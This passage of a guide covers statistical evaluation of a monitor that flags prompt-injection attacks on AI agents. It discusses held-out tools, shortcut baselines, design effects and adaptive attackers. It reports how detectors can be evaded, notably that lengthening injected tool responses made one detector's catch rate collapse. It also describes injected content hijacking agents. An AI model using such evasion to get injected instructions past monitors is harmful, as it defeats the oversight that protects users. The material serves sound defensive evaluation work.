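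Even a properly chosen threshold can vary widely between training runs. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and chose each threshold on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The company should therefore train the monitor several times and report the spread in catch rates and false alarms.

Evaluators should also finalise the split before testing. Shire and Kim published a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Readers can use it to detect changes made after the results were known, though it doesn't make the split a good one.

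### Checks for shortcuts and leakage

The first check is to compare the system with a baseline that uses only the identities of the entities in each run. *Understanding the sources of performance in deep drug response models* defines a drug average baseline, which predicts each drug's mean response in the training data and uses no information about the drug's structure or the cells. On a random split, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues found that the drug's average alone explained 67.5% of the variance, and adding the cell line's average raised this to 73.6%. About half the models they tested were not significantly better than the baseline that used both averages.

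For the monitor, the equivalent baseline scores a run by how often its tools appeared in attacked training runs. The company also needs a baseline for organisations, because the organisations in every cell of the table appeared in training. Suppose its staff planted most of the attacks at three organisations, so that 90% of the runs there are attacked, compared with 33% at the other seven. A baseline that uses only the organisation then has an AUROC of 0.74. Holding out tools and attack families does not remove this advantage, and real attackers won't follow the same pattern.

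Next, the company can train a classifier to guess the organisation from the monitor's input. If the classifier is right much more than 10% of the time, the monitor could use the same information, as Fomin found with prompts from different datasets. To see whether this affects the score, the company can calculate AUROC separately within each organisation, where knowing the organisation doesn't help.

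A permutation test shows how much of the score the shortcut could explain. The company shuffles the labels among the runs of each organisation, retrains the monitor on them, and repeats this many times. The shuffling preserves each organisation's share of attacks but breaks the link between a run's content and its label. In the example, the monitor could still reach about 0.74 with shuffled labels. If it scores 0.76 with the true labels, it may have learned little beyond the shortcut. To check for leakage between related records, the company should instead shuffle labels between whole groups, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with patients.

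Retraining for every shuffle takes time, so evaluators sometimes keep the original predictions and shuffle only the labels used to score them. Korkmaz tested this shortcut on simulated data with no real signal. It gave false positives in 7.8% of cases instead of the intended 5%, and in 10.5% of cases when the data had 100 features. The shortcut also can't distinguish a real signal from leakage, since either one makes the original predictions better than chance.

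Finally, the company should use the monitor's input to find the training run most similar to each test run, then read a sample of the closest pairs. If it finds near-duplicates, it should put them in the same group and repeat the test. If the monitor contains a pretrained language model, none of these checks shows whether the held-out tools are new to that model. The company might therefore also add a few tools that it invented after the model's release.

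### How much information the test contains

Just under 2,000 of the ordinary test runs call exactly one of the 20 new tools, about 100 per tool. Suppose the monitor flags 4% of these runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 3.1% to 4.9%, which would support the claim that the flag rate is at most 5%.

But runs of the same tool are not independent. If one tool returns long pages full of instructions, for example, the monitor may flag many of its runs. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two runs of the same tool. In the random-effects model, this is s_u²/(s_u² + s_e²). If each result has variance v, the sum of n results for one tool has variance

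n v + n(n − 1)ρ v,

which is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance for independent runs. This factor is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the survey statistician Kish. With 100 runs per tool and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. The 2,000 runs therefore contain as much information as 2,000/20.8, or about 96, independent ones. The interval then runs from almost zero to about 8%, and the claim is no longer supported.

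| New tools | Runs per tool | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 4.8 | 83 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20.8 | 96 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 4.8 | 417 |

However many runs you do, 20 tools can't give you more information than 100 independent runs would (20/0.2). Spreading 2,000 runs over 100 tools instead of 20 gives more than four times as much information, which is another reason to rotate the held-out tools.

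Large datasets can be misleading for the same reason. Bernett, Iversen and colleagues used one with about 400,000 drug responses, but these come from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds. Treating each response as independent, an error called *pseudoreplication*, can make differences between models look more certain than they are.

The company won't know ρ in advance, but it can estimate the uncertainty from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups, for benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage. The *evalci* software library (2026) calculates them. With few groups, however, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and warns that, with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.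 *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers a Bayesian model of the groups as an alternative.

Another method is to resample by entity. The company draws 20 tools at random from the 20 it tested, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the false-alarm rate across all the runs of the drawn tools and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates gives the interval. Each tool will be missing from about 36% of the samples (0.95^20), so if one tool causes most of the false alarms, the interval will show how much the result depends on it. Resampling individual runs would include some of that tool's runs almost every time and give an interval that is too narrow. Abbasi and colleagues resampled by task in the same way for AgentDojo, where they had 117 groups. With only 20 tools, the interval may still be somewhat too narrow.

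A perfect result needs a confidence interval too, as it did with families of AI models. Suppose the company counts an attack family as a failure if the monitor catches less than 80% of its runs, and finds no failures among the 20 families after five rounds. At 95% confidence, up to about 14% of all families could still be failures (0.86^20 is about 5%). This again assumes that the 20 families are a random sample, but attackers have a strong incentive to use attacks that the sample doesn't represent.

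### Average and worst case

As with the scam detector, the average catch rate depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers can change. Suppose the monitor catches 97% of attacks from each of 19 families and 40% from the twentieth. The average over families is about 94%, above the promised 90%, but an attacker who always uses the twentieth family will evade detection 60% of the time.

In published results, detection rates vary widely across kinds of input. Shire and Kim trained a detector that caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code but nearly all attacks in other prompts. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released detectors using ordinary direct prompts, then tested the detectors on several other kinds of input with the same thresholds. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

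The company should therefore report the catch rate for every family and highlight the lowest. But the lowest of 20 measured rates is partly due to chance, especially if each family has few runs. If the true rate were 90% for every family and the company tested 25 runs from each, the lowest measured rate would average about 78%. Testing the lowest-scoring family again on fresh runs would show whether it is really harder to detect. The monitor could also do worse than the lowest rate on a family outside the test.

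### Adaptive attackers

An inductive split measures how well the monitor performs when the data changes, but not how well it performs when an attacker studies it and adapts the attack. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector. Liu describes detection rates on fixed public attacks as upper bounds, because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

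In an experiment by Abbasi and colleagues, the simpler detectors had learned that attacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to contain short tool responses. An attacker who writes part of a response can easily make it longer. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the injected response in each attacked session, the share of attacks caught by the combined model fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence model caught none. The tools and attacks were the same as before, so holding out tools or attack families would not have tested for this weakness. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent.

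Of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. To test for adaptation, the company would need a separate test in which attackers see the monitor's verdict after each attempt and can revise the attack. The company should check that the revised attacks still work on the agent, and report how the catch rate changes as the number of attempts increases.
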